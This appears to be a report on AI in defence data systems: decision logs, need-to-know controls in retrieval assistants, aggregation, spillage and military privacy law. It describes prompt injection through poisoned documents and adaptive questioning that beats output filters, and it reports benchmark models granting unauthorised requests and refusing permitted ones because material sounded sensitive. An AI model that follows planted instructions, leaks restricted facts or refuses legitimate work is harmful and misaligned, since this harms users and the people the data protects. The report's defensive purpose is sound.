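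They break data handling into separate practices, each of which gives a force a place to intervene. The force should collect data for a defined purpose, remove errors, label the data and protect it from tampering, such as an enemy planting false examples. It also has to manage storage, transfer, archiving and deletion. They describe testing the model with inputs designed to fool it, checking that an update has not made it worse, and evaluating it with data from real operating conditions. They draw lessons from civilian fields such as health care and finance, but acknowledge that these lessons have limits in military use.

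Data hygiene, Afina and Grand-Clément's term for keeping data accurate and relevant throughout its life, is the practice that bears most directly on Minab. Cleaning a database once, before a system enters service, would not have helped if the building changed use later. Data hygiene also requires people with the time and authority to do it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already had alerts for old intelligence. A stronger rule would have kept a flagged entry off the strike list until a named analyst had checked it, so that ignoring the alert would have required a deliberate decision by someone accountable for it.

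### What a log has to record

Eleven days after the Minab strike, investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information had reached Central Command, according to a New York Times report cited by Gizmodo. A decision log is a record made at the time that lets someone else later trace how information reached the people who used it. For the strike on Building 14, the log would need six kinds of entry.

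| Entry | What to keep | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every document and image the system used, with its version and date of observation | Whether the file rested on a 2016 report |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and any standing instructions | Whether an update had changed the ranking |
| Prompt | The user's request and the passages the system retrieved for it | Whether the planner asked about civilians |
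| Output | The text, scores and images as they appeared on screen | Whether the summary omitted the date |
| Human action | What each person opened, changed, approved or refused, and why | Whether anyone looked at the original report |
| Time | When each step took place | Whether the officer had four minutes or 20 seconds |

Rerunning a saved prompt may not reproduce the original recommendation, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time an inquiry begins. Even a complete log can show only that a file was open for four minutes, not that the officer read it.

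A good log is also a security risk, because a spy who copied it would get the names of suspects and bystanders, reports from informants, intercepted messages and the sites a force is considering attacking. A force therefore has good reason to limit what the log contains and who can open it. But deleting the log early can destroy evidence. If Central Command had erased its records of the Minab strike after 90 days, they would have been lost at the end of May, almost four months before the UN mission reported.

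As a compromise, the log can store a reference to each source and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The log then shows which version the system used without holding another copy of an informant's report. This works only if the force keeps the original for as long as the log.

A force could also keep full records for targeting and delete routine ones sooner, but it can't always tell them apart at the time, as with the planner's summary of the fuel depot reports. Keeping every GenAI.mil prompt forever would create an enormous store of sensitive material. The force could instead keep every query for a few months and then delete those that no operation had used, as long as each plan links to the queries used to make it.

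## Who may see what in a defence knowledge system

The rules on who may open a decision log also cover the reports behind it. Armed forces wrote most of these rules for paper documents, which one person requests and a keeper hands over or withholds. A chat assistant that answers from a document store draws on many documents at once and produces a new text, which at first has no keeper and no marking.

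### The handling rules

Anyone who reads classified information needs a clearance for its classification level and a need-to-know, which means that an assigned task requires the information. A Secret clearance alone therefore does not give access to every Secret document. For example, an officer who ships one battalion's vehicles has no need to read another battalion's war plan.

The agency that produced a document can restrict it further. Under originator control, recipients need that agency's permission to pass the document on or use it in a new one, which helps to protect informants. Release markings show which countries' personnel may read it. Americans and Britons with the right clearance and a need to know may read a document marked "REL TO USA, GBR", while "NOFORN" bars foreign nationals.

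Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that law or policy requires the US government to protect. Department of Defense (DoD) training material for 2026 gives technical data, personal information and health records as examples. Readers don't need a clearance to see CUI, but they do need a lawful government purpose, so they may not open a colleague's medical file out of curiosity.

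The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and is the highest level for unclassified data, as Vincent explains, and Level 6 covers Secret data. An Impact Level determines which documents a system may hold, but not which users may see them. A Level 6 service could be secure against outsiders and still show all its Secret reports to everyone with a login.

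The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises how the US government handles classified and controlled unclassified information, confirmed in a March notice that existing orders and regulations apply in full to AI systems (ISOO, 2026). The notice also prohibits staff from entering either kind of information into a tool that connects to the internet or to other systems without the right accreditation.

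### What GenAI.mil may hold

GenAI.mil has Level 5 accreditation, which covers its version of ChatGPT, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026) reported that the Navy Department ordered all its commands to move to the platform by 30 April. The platform's data rules therefore now affect much ordinary staff work.

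Those rules have loosened. In January, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) allowed CUI but barred personal information, health information and anything classified, even though personal information is itself a kind of CUI. By 29 November the authorisation covered 36 categories of personal information, according to a guide for Marines, the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*. They include Social Security numbers, biometrics, religious preference and information about children. The authorisation allows the platform to hold such records, but privacy law separately governs what the department may do with them.

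Users still may not enter protected health information or classified information of any grade. The health rule is hard to apply because "medical information" is one of the 36 permitted categories, while medical records and mental health information remain forbidden. A sergeant could reasonably be unsure whether the rule allows an entry saying that a soldier can't march until May because of a broken ankle. The guide advises users to leave out anything doubtful.

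GenAI.mil also searches the web, which seems to conflict with the ban on internet-enabled tools. It presumably uses what ISOO calls a one-way design, which lets outside information in but keeps the user's information inside a controlled boundary. Web searches make that boundary harder to maintain because the search terms leave it. If an assistant turned a prompt about a shipment into a search for the unit's name and sailing date, it would disclose both.

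For now, the document feature answers mainly from files that users upload, which they normally have the right to read. But the Marine Corps plans to connect its own data sources, and the platform's models are due to reach classified networks. Access to a shared store on a Secret network is much harder to control, because everyone on the network has the clearance and access has to be restricted mainly by need-to-know.

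### From stored document to answer

A logistics officer with a Secret clearance has to ship the 2nd Battalion's vehicles overseas. The officer asks an AI assistant on a Secret network whether the battalion will be ready to deploy on 1 March and what it still needs. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, and its store holds five relevant documents.

| Document | Marking | Main fact | May the officer read it? |
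|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle report | CUI | 31 of 40 trucks work | Yes |
| Parts schedule | CUI | Parts for the other nine arrive on 20 February | Yes |
| Commander's assessment | Secret, operations staff only | Air-defence crews will not qualify until April | No, because the task doesn't require it |
| Medical list | CUI, health information | 60 soldiers are unfit to travel | No, for the same reason |
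| British port survey | Secret, originator-controlled, named planners only | The port's crane can't lift the heaviest vehicles | No, unless Britain agrees |

The system first ingests the documents by copying them from wherever their owners keep them. This can violate originator control. The British gave their survey to named planners, so copying it into a general store gives it to a keeper they never approved. If the store were accredited only to Level 5, copying any of the Secret documents into it would also be a security breach.

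Each document then needs a machine-readable label with its grade, restrictions and permitted countries. If the label is wrong, every later check enforces the wrong rule. Old reports are especially hard to label because the marking may exist only as a stamp on a scanned page. Software can suggest labels, but *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out that sending a document to a cloud service to learn how sensitive it is creates the exposure the label should prevent. It proposes a model that runs on the organisation's own machines. A labeller with a 1% error rate would still leave 500 wrong labels in a store of 50,000 documents.

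Next, the system splits documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, which can separate text from its marking. Classified US documents normally carry a marking on every paragraph and page. If the software drops those markings, a Secret paragraph becomes text of unknown sensitivity. If it gives every passage the whole document's classification, it hides harmless paragraphs from people who could use them. The safest method is to keep each paragraph's marking with it, along with any restriction on the whole document.

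To index the passages, the system converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from these numbers, so the index needs the same protection as the documents. Deletion from the index can also be incomplete. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 studies on protecting such systems, describes research in which deleted entries stayed recoverable until someone rebuilt the index. If Britain withdraws its survey, operators need to delete its index entries as well as the file, and may have to rebuild the index.

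Need-to-know is most at risk during retrieval. An assistant may connect to the store through its own account, which can open everything, so the search has to apply the current permissions of the officer asking. If the officer changes jobs on Friday and Monday's search uses last week's list, it will still have access to information the officer no longer needs. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, recommend keeping the text, the index and the permissions in one database so that they stay consistent. In their tests on 50,000 documents, this eliminated leaks between customers who shared a system.

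Readiness data is often stored in a database instead of in reports, and a user may have permission to see only some of its columns. An officer might be allowed to see a battalion's truck figures but not its medical figures. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the unit, the subject area and the individual field. Software outside the language model should make these checks before the query runs.

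An answer generated by the model needs a marking too. It normally takes the highest grade among its sources, and only countries that may read all the sources may read the answer. If one report is open to the United States and Britain and another to the United States and Australia, only the United States may read a summary that draws on both. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should check the permissions of everyone who will receive a text, including people copied on an email, and not just those of the person who asked for it. Otherwise, the officer's answer could reach a shipping contractor through a shared plan.

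The system's log can end up holding extracts from every restricted document in the store, and a technician who maintains it may have no need-to-know for any of them. Saved chats raise a similar problem, since an officer who changes jobs may still have a year of old answers drawn from documents they no longer need to see.

### Why filtering the finished answer leaks

A system that filters before retrieval searches only the vehicle report and the parts schedule. The officer learns that 31 trucks work and that parts for the rest arrive on 20 February. This reveals nothing restricted, but the officer may wrongly conclude that the battalion will be ready. Every answer should therefore carry a notice that it covers only documents the user may read. A notice shown only when the system had withheld something would reveal that a restricted document exists.

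A system that filters the finished answer gives the model all five documents. The model drafts, "No. The trucks will be ready, but the air-defence crews will not qualify until April, 60 soldiers are unfit, and the port can't unload the heaviest vehicles." The filter deletes everything that came from the restricted documents and leaves "No. The trucks will be ready." The officer now knows that something other than trucks is keeping the battalion from being ready. If the officer then asks about 1 April and 1 May, the change from "no" to "yes" reveals roughly when it will be ready. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so four questions can identify one month in a year. A filter can't catch these answers because they contain no phrases from the commander's assessment.

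Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It reduced the copying of longer passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The model was small and the documents came from Wikipedia and scientific papers, so the percentage doesn't carry over to a defence system. A defence system that relied on such a filter would still have the same weakness, because a filter that looks for wording can't recognise every way of expressing a fact.

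Filtering first can also make answers better. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested this on 10,000 simulated histories of a personal assistant that talks to several people. With permission checks before ranking, no forbidden item reached the model in 200,000 trials, as expected if the design works. An unfiltered search let forbidden items through in 82% of its trials. More surprisingly, filtering raised the share of needed items among the top five results by 30 percentage points, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

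Some systems instead search everything and remove forbidden passages just before the model receives the rest. This keeps forbidden material out of the answer but can leave the model with very little to use. If the officer may read 2% of the store and the system fetches the 20 closest passages, the chance that none of them is permitted is two in three, assuming that permitted passages are no more likely than others to match. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that such a system placed all the needed passages in its top five when the store held 100 passages, but found only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000. Databases that apply permissions during the search avoided the problem.

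*Securing the Agent* recorded no leaks from this late filtering, whereas Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. The results most likely differ because the two studies counted different things. Forbidden passages can still go through other parts of the software, such as a ranking model, before the filter removes them. That may be tolerable if every part has Secret accreditation, but not if one of them is an outside service.

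Leaving the decision to the language model is less reliable than any of these filters. *SudoBench* (2026) tested whether models carry out authorised requests and refuse unauthorised ones. Even with full information about permissions, the models let through 14% of the unauthorised requests and failed to complete almost four in ten of the authorised ones. On 12 tasks about authorisation in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86% of the time without help, and its failures caused no substantive harm. That pass rate is good for a model but poor for access control, since a database rule applied to a correct label gives the same result every time.

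### Binding the label to the data

An allied headquarters has to enforce many countries' rules in one data store. Each country defines its own classification grades, so software has to identify which country's system a label such as "Secret" or "Confidential" belongs to. Britain, for example, abolished its Confidential grade in 2014.

The NATO standard STANAG 4774 sets a common format for confidentiality labels, so a British system can read an American label without a clerk retyping it. Each label identifies the security policy, the classification and further categories, such as release to particular countries. A second NATO standard, STANAG 4778, covers how to bind a label to a piece of data. The binding can use a digital signature, so that software can detect whether someone has altered the file or swapped its label.

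These standards suit a wider move from protecting networks to protecting the data itself. Federal News Network's *The Army's Unified Network Plan 2.0* (2025), a commentary on US Army plans, supports open formats that keep a file protected wherever it goes. One such format, the Zero Trust Data Format, encrypts the file and packages it with its access rules. A server releases the key only to users who meet those rules.

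A signature proves that nobody has changed the label since someone applied it, but it does not prove that the label was right. If a clerk wrongly marks the commander's assessment as CUI, the standard will preserve the mistake. Retrieval also takes text out of the signed file. Once the system splits the British survey into passages, each passage needs a new label bound to it, and so does any answer that draws on that passage. A force could therefore adopt both standards for its documents and still lose the protection inside its chat assistant.

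### Facts that are secret only together

Even when every document is correctly labelled, someone can combine several to learn a secret that none of them contains. For example, four unclassified records might separately show that the 2nd Battalion has ordered 600 sets of arctic clothing, that it has cancelled leave from 20 February, that the Army has chartered two ships for 1 March, and that someone has booked berths in a Norwegian port. Together they reveal which unit is going where and when, information the force may be keeping secret.

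This is called aggregation, and classification rules cover it. According to the DoD training material, unclassified information may become classified when combined. The executive order on classified information allows a compilation to be classified when it reveals a connection that the separate items do not. But someone has to notice the connection first. A store of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs, and even checking every pair would not reveal the deployment above, which emerges only from four documents together.

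An analyst might once have needed weeks to find the four records, but an assistant built on a language model can combine them in seconds if someone asks for everything about the battalion in February. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, warns that models can infer sensitive facts from harmless fragments and so bypass permissions set on individual documents. Pentagon officials fear that a model could combine unclassified material from its training data and unintentionally produce classified information, according to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

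Filtering before retrieval doesn't help, because the user is allowed to read each of the four records. A force can check the answer itself, for instance by holding any text that combines a unit, a place and a future date until a security officer has read it. This would catch the Norwegian deployment but miss any combination that nobody had thought to list. It would also delay many harmless travel plans. Restricting a few especially revealing records, such as ship charters, may work better with less disruption, since the picture is incomplete without them.

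### Information in the wrong place

Spillage occurs when information ends up on a system not accredited to hold it. The familiar case is a user pasting a Secret paragraph into an unclassified chat. Aggregation can also cause spillage. On GenAI.mil, a user could upload four permitted documents and receive a summary that ought to be Secret.

Cleaning up a spill is harder than with a misdirected email because the text may exist in the uploaded file, the passages, the index, the chat history, the log, the backups and any document someone later wrote from the answer. Security staff therefore need a record of where each piece of text went. Users who notice a spill should stop and report it, because forwarding the text as proof creates another copy, and deleting it may destroy evidence of where else it went.

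Training a model on sensitive text can make the problem permanent. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to unrelated users. Retrieval leaves the commander's assessment in a store, where a system can check permissions and an owner can delete it, whereas a trained model holds no separate copy to delete or label. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* extends its permission checks to models trained on an organisation's own text. In a defence setting, this would mean that only people allowed to read all the training documents should use the model, which is a strong reason to prefer retrieval for anything restricted. Whether a supplier may train on what users type depends on its contract.

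Documents can also contain hostile instructions. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one body of text, and may treat a sentence in a passage as a command. An enemy could hide such a sentence in a public report that a force later adds to its store. Filtering before retrieval limits the damage, because an instruction can't make the model reveal a document it never received. The instruction could still distort the answer or, if the assistant can send messages or change files, trigger an action. Those functions therefore need their own permissions and, for anything important, a person's approval.

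Screening out suspicious documents can make ordinary search results worse. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested a filter against planted documents. On one collection of scientific texts, a strict setting reduced the share of searches that returned a planted document to 5.3%, but a standard score for the quality of ordinary search results fell from 0.465 to 0.082 because the filter also removed much of the real evidence.

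### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The best-documented failure of access control in a recent US system involved Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), an Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and tested a working version in the field eight weeks later.

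"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," wrote Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, in an internal memo on 5 September 2025, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log recorded what they did. Some applications from other companies had not had an Army security assessment. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three more each had over 200 that needed checking. Pomerleau quotes Chiulli complaining of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process" in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

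Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already resolved the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Neither company disputed in its reply that the main finding was correct on 5 September. Palantir's reply also does not address access, because a system built entirely from secure parts can still let every user see everything. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing security risks. Army officials said they had fixed the problems immediately, according to dev.ua.

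The programme went ahead. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the platform's common data layer, with Palantir still a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), which reported from a large exercise in California. Security teams now scan software continuously, and in recent testing the platform automatically isolated an application that was behaving oddly. The Army has requested $4 billion for the next stage.

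This is good evidence of progress on unchecked software. But scanning does not enforce need-to-know, and the public record has less about whether the Army can now control who sees what. A convincing test would have soldiers with different clearances and tasks request the same documents, then compare what each could open with what the rules allow.

Access controls also have to work in the field. With an earlier version of the tablet software, troops had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves or riding in moving vehicles. After commanders complained, suppliers redesigned it so that soldiers could log in once while other checks ran in the background. Otherwise, soldiers might well have started sharing unlocked tablets, which would have made any rule based on identity ineffective.

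### What over-restriction costs

The access rules work as intended, but they keep the logistics officer from seeing the British port survey, so the officer sends the battalion's heaviest vehicles to a port that can't unload them.

Need-to-know depends on someone predicting who will need a piece of information, a weakness that the US commission on the 11 September attacks criticised in 2004. Whoever chose the survey's named readers included the planners but forgot the people who load the ships. A similar gap may have mattered at Minab, where others reportedly missed an analyst's note about the site. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, described the same difficulty, complaining of data "siloed in all these different places".

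AI can make over-restriction worse. In *SudoBench*, 22% of one group of failures came from models that refused because the material sounded sensitive, without citing a rule against access. Such a refusal is especially harmful when the user takes it for a real prohibition and stops looking. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. Some of that loss is avoidable, since permission checks inside the search can protect documents without losing permitted ones. But no search method can help an officer whose job is missing from the list of permitted readers.

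Srivastav, Pape and colleagues argue in *Contextual Candour* (2026) that labels on whole documents will always hide or reveal too much, because documents mix sensitive and ordinary facts. They give the model everything and train it to adjust the detail of its answer to the user's role. A junior employee might learn that sales are rising, while an executive also gets the profit targets. They are right about mixed documents, and the port survey is a good example. But their trained models disclosed the appropriate amount in only 53% to 90% of cases. Even at the top of that range, one answer in ten reveals too much or too little, an error rate far too high for Secret information.

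To reach the same goal, intelligence agencies have long put a less sensitive version of a report below a "tear line", so that more people can read that part. Britain could have written "this port cannot unload vehicles over 50 tonnes" for every logistics officer and kept the rest of the survey for its named planners. That sentence would have its own label, and the system could retrieve it without exposing the full survey to the model. Writing the less sensitive version takes time from someone who knows the subject, but only once per report.

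When an officer needs information that nobody foresaw, the system could pass the question to the owners of relevant restricted documents without telling the officer that any exist. The British owner would see that someone was planning a shipment through the port and could decide to release the crane's limit. In an emergency, a force might let users open a restricted document at once if they give a reason, which a security officer reviews the next day. This would suit the port survey better than a list of informants, because one improper look at the list could get someone killed.

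## How privacy law applies to defence ministries

Access controls in a defence knowledge system mostly protect secrecy, the state's interest in keeping information from its enemies. Privacy protects the people the information is about, including from the state that holds it. If an army keeps soldiers' counselling notes on a well-guarded Secret network but lets promotion boards search them, it preserves secrecy but violates the soldiers' privacy by using what they told a counsellor against them. A leaked timetable for ammunition ships breaches secrecy but not privacy, because it reveals nothing about an identifiable person.

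Privacy law mainly covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Information can identify someone without naming them, since everyone in a battalion may know who "the only female dentist" is.

### The US Privacy Act

The *Privacy Act of 1974, As Amended* governs the records that US federal agencies keep on individuals, and it has no general exemption for defence. It defines an individual as a US citizen or permanent resident, so an Afghan who interpreted for American troops has no rights under it before gaining either status. Its definition of a record includes medical and employment history.

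Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records". *Privacy Act Overview* (2025) describes this as a group of records that someone can retrieve by a name or other personal identifier. The statute is slightly narrower, and courts have generally looked at how staff actually retrieve records, not at what the software allows. For each system, the agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, explaining whom the records cover, what they contain, how the agency uses them and how people can see their own. An official who wilfully runs a system of records without a notice commits an offence punishable by a fine of up to $5,000.

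A chat assistant can turn an ordinary folder into a system of records. Units write after-action reports on what went well and badly in an exercise or operation, and usually file them by date. The reports may name Captain Reyes, but nobody looks them up by name. Once an assistant can search them, a personnel officer can ask for everything about Reyes. If staff do this routinely, the department may need a public notice for a folder whose contents haven't changed. According to *Privacy Act Overview*, a supervisor's private notes fall outside the Act if the agency doesn't use them to make decisions, but may come under it once they become part of one. An officer who uploads such notes for help with a performance evaluation could therefore bring them under the Act.

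The US Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) lists ten exemptions to the Act. One covers material compiled in anticipation of a civil lawsuit, two let agencies lift most of the Act's duties, and seven are narrower. Of the two broad exemptions, one covers CIA records, according to the US Department of Defense's *Privacy Act Exemptions*, and the other is for criminal law enforcement. Most Pentagon records therefore qualify only for the narrower exemptions, if any. One of these protects classified information. Another covers evaluations for promotion in the armed services, but only where disclosure would identify a source to whom the government had promised confidentiality.

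Of the Privacy Act's ten exemptions, only the one for lawsuits applies automatically. The US Department of Justice's *Ten Exemptions* explains that the head of an agency must issue a rule before the agency can use any of the others. Even under the two broadest exemptions, the agency must still follow the limits on disclosure and publish most of the required notice about its record system. In *Cummings v. Department of the Navy* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the doctrine preventing service members from suing over injuries connected with their service does not bar claims under the Act.

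A privacy impact assessment examines what personal data a computer system will hold, why the agency needs it and how the agency will protect it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires one before an agency develops or buys a system that handles identifiable information about the public, and Pentagon policy extends the requirement to systems that hold information about its own staff. National security systems are exempt, including those used for intelligence, command and control, and other work critical to military missions. Routine payroll, logistics and personnel applications do not count as mission-critical, but any system whose contents are always handled as classified is exempt. A searchable store of personnel files would therefore normally need an assessment on an unclassified network but not on a Secret one, even though the Privacy Act would apply to both and the risk to soldiers' privacy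 could be just as great.

These rules do not guarantee good security. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Data Breach Exposed Unencrypted Social Security Numbers for Months* (September 2026) reported that a Defense Department server had exposed the details of 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died.

### European law

Article 2(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, excludes activities outside the scope of EU law and member states' work under the common foreign and security policy. Since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, a defence ministry might conclude that the GDPR doesn't apply to it at all.

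The EU's Court of Justice reads the exclusion more narrowly. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), a case about public access to drivers' penalty points, it held that the exclusion covers data processing only in activities intended to safeguard national security or in activities of the same category, and that being carried out by a public authority is not enough. Weeks later, in a Slovenian soldier's claim for overtime pay for guard duty, the Court held that EU working-time law excludes some military activities, such as actual operations, but not the armed forces as a whole. The same reasoning would keep a soldier's payslips and sick-leave records under the GDPR, although the case was not about privacy.

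Where the GDPR applies, Article 23 allows governments to pass laws restricting people's rights for defence purposes. *Bytes and Battles* stresses that such restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, and that each use needs its own justification. Governments can also extend the rules beyond what EU law requires. Germany, for example, applies the GDPR to public bodies' activities outside the scope of EU law unless a German statute provides otherwise.

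The EU's AI Act has a clearer military exclusion. The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company. The word "exclusively" limits this, so if a ministry uses one chat assistant both to plan operations and to rank applicants for civilian jobs, the exclusion is unlikely to cover the second use. The exclusion also does not affect the GDPR, which can still protect personal data in an AI system that falls outside the AI Act.

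Convention 108 is a 1981 data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It lets states exclude whole categories of files by declaration. The modernised version, Convention 108+, removes that option. States may still make exceptions for defence, but only by law and where necessary and proportionate, and they must provide independent and effective review. The new version needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by mid-2025.

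### The British exemption

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU and applies it to defence, with an exemption set out in *Exemptions for manual unstructured processing and for national security and defence purposes* (2018), a chapter of the Data Protection Act 2018. Section 26 lifts a duty only if this "is required" to safeguard national security or for defence purposes. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) can then set aside most data protection principles, people's rights to see and correct their data, the duty to report a breach and much of the regulator's power to investigate.

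Section 26 always leaves several duties in place. The ministry needs a lawful basis for using the data, and appropriate safeguards for sensitive kinds such as health records. It can replace the ordinary security rule with a special one, but must still take security measures that match the risk. For automated processing, it must be possible to establish "the precise details of any processing that takes place". An assistant that kept no record of who had searched for whose file would not meet this requirement. When processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the ministry must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, the European counterpart of the American privacy assessment.

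The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the British privacy regulator. Its *National security and defence exemption* explains that "required" means reasonably necessary. An organisation has to decide this case by case, must be able to link complying with the particular duty to a real possibility of harm, and can't use the exemption to avoid embarrassment. This guidance covers only national security. Because section 26 also uses "required" for defence, the same test should apply. But the ICO has yet to publish its defence guidance, so the MoD has nothing from the regulator on how far "defence purposes" extends.

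A cabinet minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed for national security, although people directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. No such certificates exist for defence purposes, so the ministry must be ready to justify each use of the exemption.

Section 88 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* narrowed the exemption slightly when it took effect on 5 September 2025. The MoD can no longer use the exemption to remove a person's right to complain to the Commissioner, but it may still prevent the Commissioner from investigating the complaint.

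### Whether defence is exempt

A defence ministry is wholly exempt from privacy law only if the law excludes military activity, everything the ministry does is military activity, and the exemption removes every duty.

The GDPR does not cover operations that safeguard national security, so some military activity in the EU falls outside it. However, the Court of Justice does not treat all of a defence ministry's work as military. British and American privacy laws apply to defence but allow exemptions, none of which removes every duty. American law also distinguishes personnel management from mission-critical systems.

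| Record | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian clerk's pay | The GDPR applies | The law applies, with little reason for an exemption | The Privacy Act applies |
| A soldier's promotion report | The GDPR most likely applies | The law applies, and the ministry may withhold parts that would harm defence | The Privacy Act applies, but the agency may protect confidential sources |
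| The crew list for a secret mission | Probably outside the GDPR | The law applies, but the ministry can probably refuse access | The Privacy Act applies, but the agency may withhold classified parts if it has issued a rule |
| A list of local interpreters abroad | Depends on the activity | The law applies whatever their nationality | Mostly outside the Privacy Act, which covers citizens and permanent residents |

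The ICO lets organisations withhold facts that look harmless alone but would help an enemy when combined. Supporters of a broad exemption can fairly cite this risk, and it may justify refusing to release a list of cancelled leave, but it doesn't justify leaving an error in a soldier's leave balance uncorrected.

### One brigade's files in one system

Suppose a British brigade wants a chat assistant that can search its personnel files, medical notes, emails and after-action reports. Much of the assistant's work would be ordinary administration, so privacy law applies in full by default, and the brigade has to justify any exception.

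| Documents | Why the brigade has them | What the system should hold | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | To pay, post and promote people | Rank, skills and postings, without bank details or family problems | Staff delete the copy when a person leaves the brigade |
| Medical notes | To treat people | Only a grade showing whether each person can deploy | A new grade replaces the old one |
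| Emails | To do daily work | Shared mailboxes for planning and supply, not those of chaplains or welfare officers | The system deletes them after a year unless staff file them as records |
| After-action reports | To learn from exercises and operations | The lessons, with roles in place of names where possible | Staff keep the lessons but delete the named version when any follow-up ends |

The lawful basis for using personal data would usually be that the ministry needs it to perform a public task. Consent would be a poor basis, because junior personnel can't easily refuse a senior officer. Medical notes need an additional justification, such as occupational health, or defence purposes with appropriate safeguards.

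Purpose limitation restricts how the brigade may reuse data it collected for another purpose. Doctors wrote the medical notes to treat people, but planners would search them to find out how many soldiers can deploy. British forces already have medical grades that show this without revealing a diagnosis. To let planners search the notes under the defence exemption, the ministry would have to show why the grades were not enough. It might be able to do so in the hours after a suspected chemical attack, when planners need to know who has which symptoms, but not for an ordinary exercise.

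Data minimisation means holding only what the purpose requires. If 4,000 members of a brigade each send 30 emails on each of 250 working days, the brigade produces 30 million emails a year, and many will mention somebody's illness, debts or divorce. Indexing them all in case they prove useful would be hard to justify. Replacing names with roles in after-action reports often helps, but "the second truck's driver" is still personal data if the reader can look up who was driving.

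A report's retention period also has to cover the copies in the index, saved chats and later summaries, because removing them after the report expires is as hard as removing spilled classified text.

Corporal Hall, a member of the brigade, asks the ministry for a copy of all the personal data it holds on her, and it normally has a month to reply. The assistant helps by finding mentions of her in thousands of documents that no clerk would have opened. But a search for "Hall" will miss an email that calls her "the new medic", and may return another Corporal Hall's disciplinary record, so a person has to check the results. The ministry may remove tactical details whose release would harm defence, but that doesn't justify withholding a paragraph about her timekeeping.

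Hall then finds a report that blames her for crashing a truck, but the driver was the other Corporal Hall. Correcting the original report is easy enough, but someone also has to find the indexed passages and every summary that repeated the mistake.

A recent failure at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, shows what can happen when there is no plan for correcting data. In October 2024 the department introduced a border system called Helios, which stopped staff from amending records and left corrections to the owner of the source data. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the department had no dedicated way to report errors and told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, so it was almost impossible to tell which record needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to a team that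 could no longer make the changes. The ICO found that wrong data had led to people being detained for extra checks, and it reprimanded the department in November 2026. An assistant that searches copies of other units' documents would have the same weakness unless correction requests reached the documents' owners and the owners' corrections updated the index.

If an agency refuses a person's request to amend a record, the US Privacy Act lets them add a statement of disagreement, which the agency must include when it later discloses the disputed part. A search system that splits documents into passages might retrieve a disputed accusation on page 2 without the statement on page 9. Designers can prevent this by attaching a notice of the dispute to the passage.

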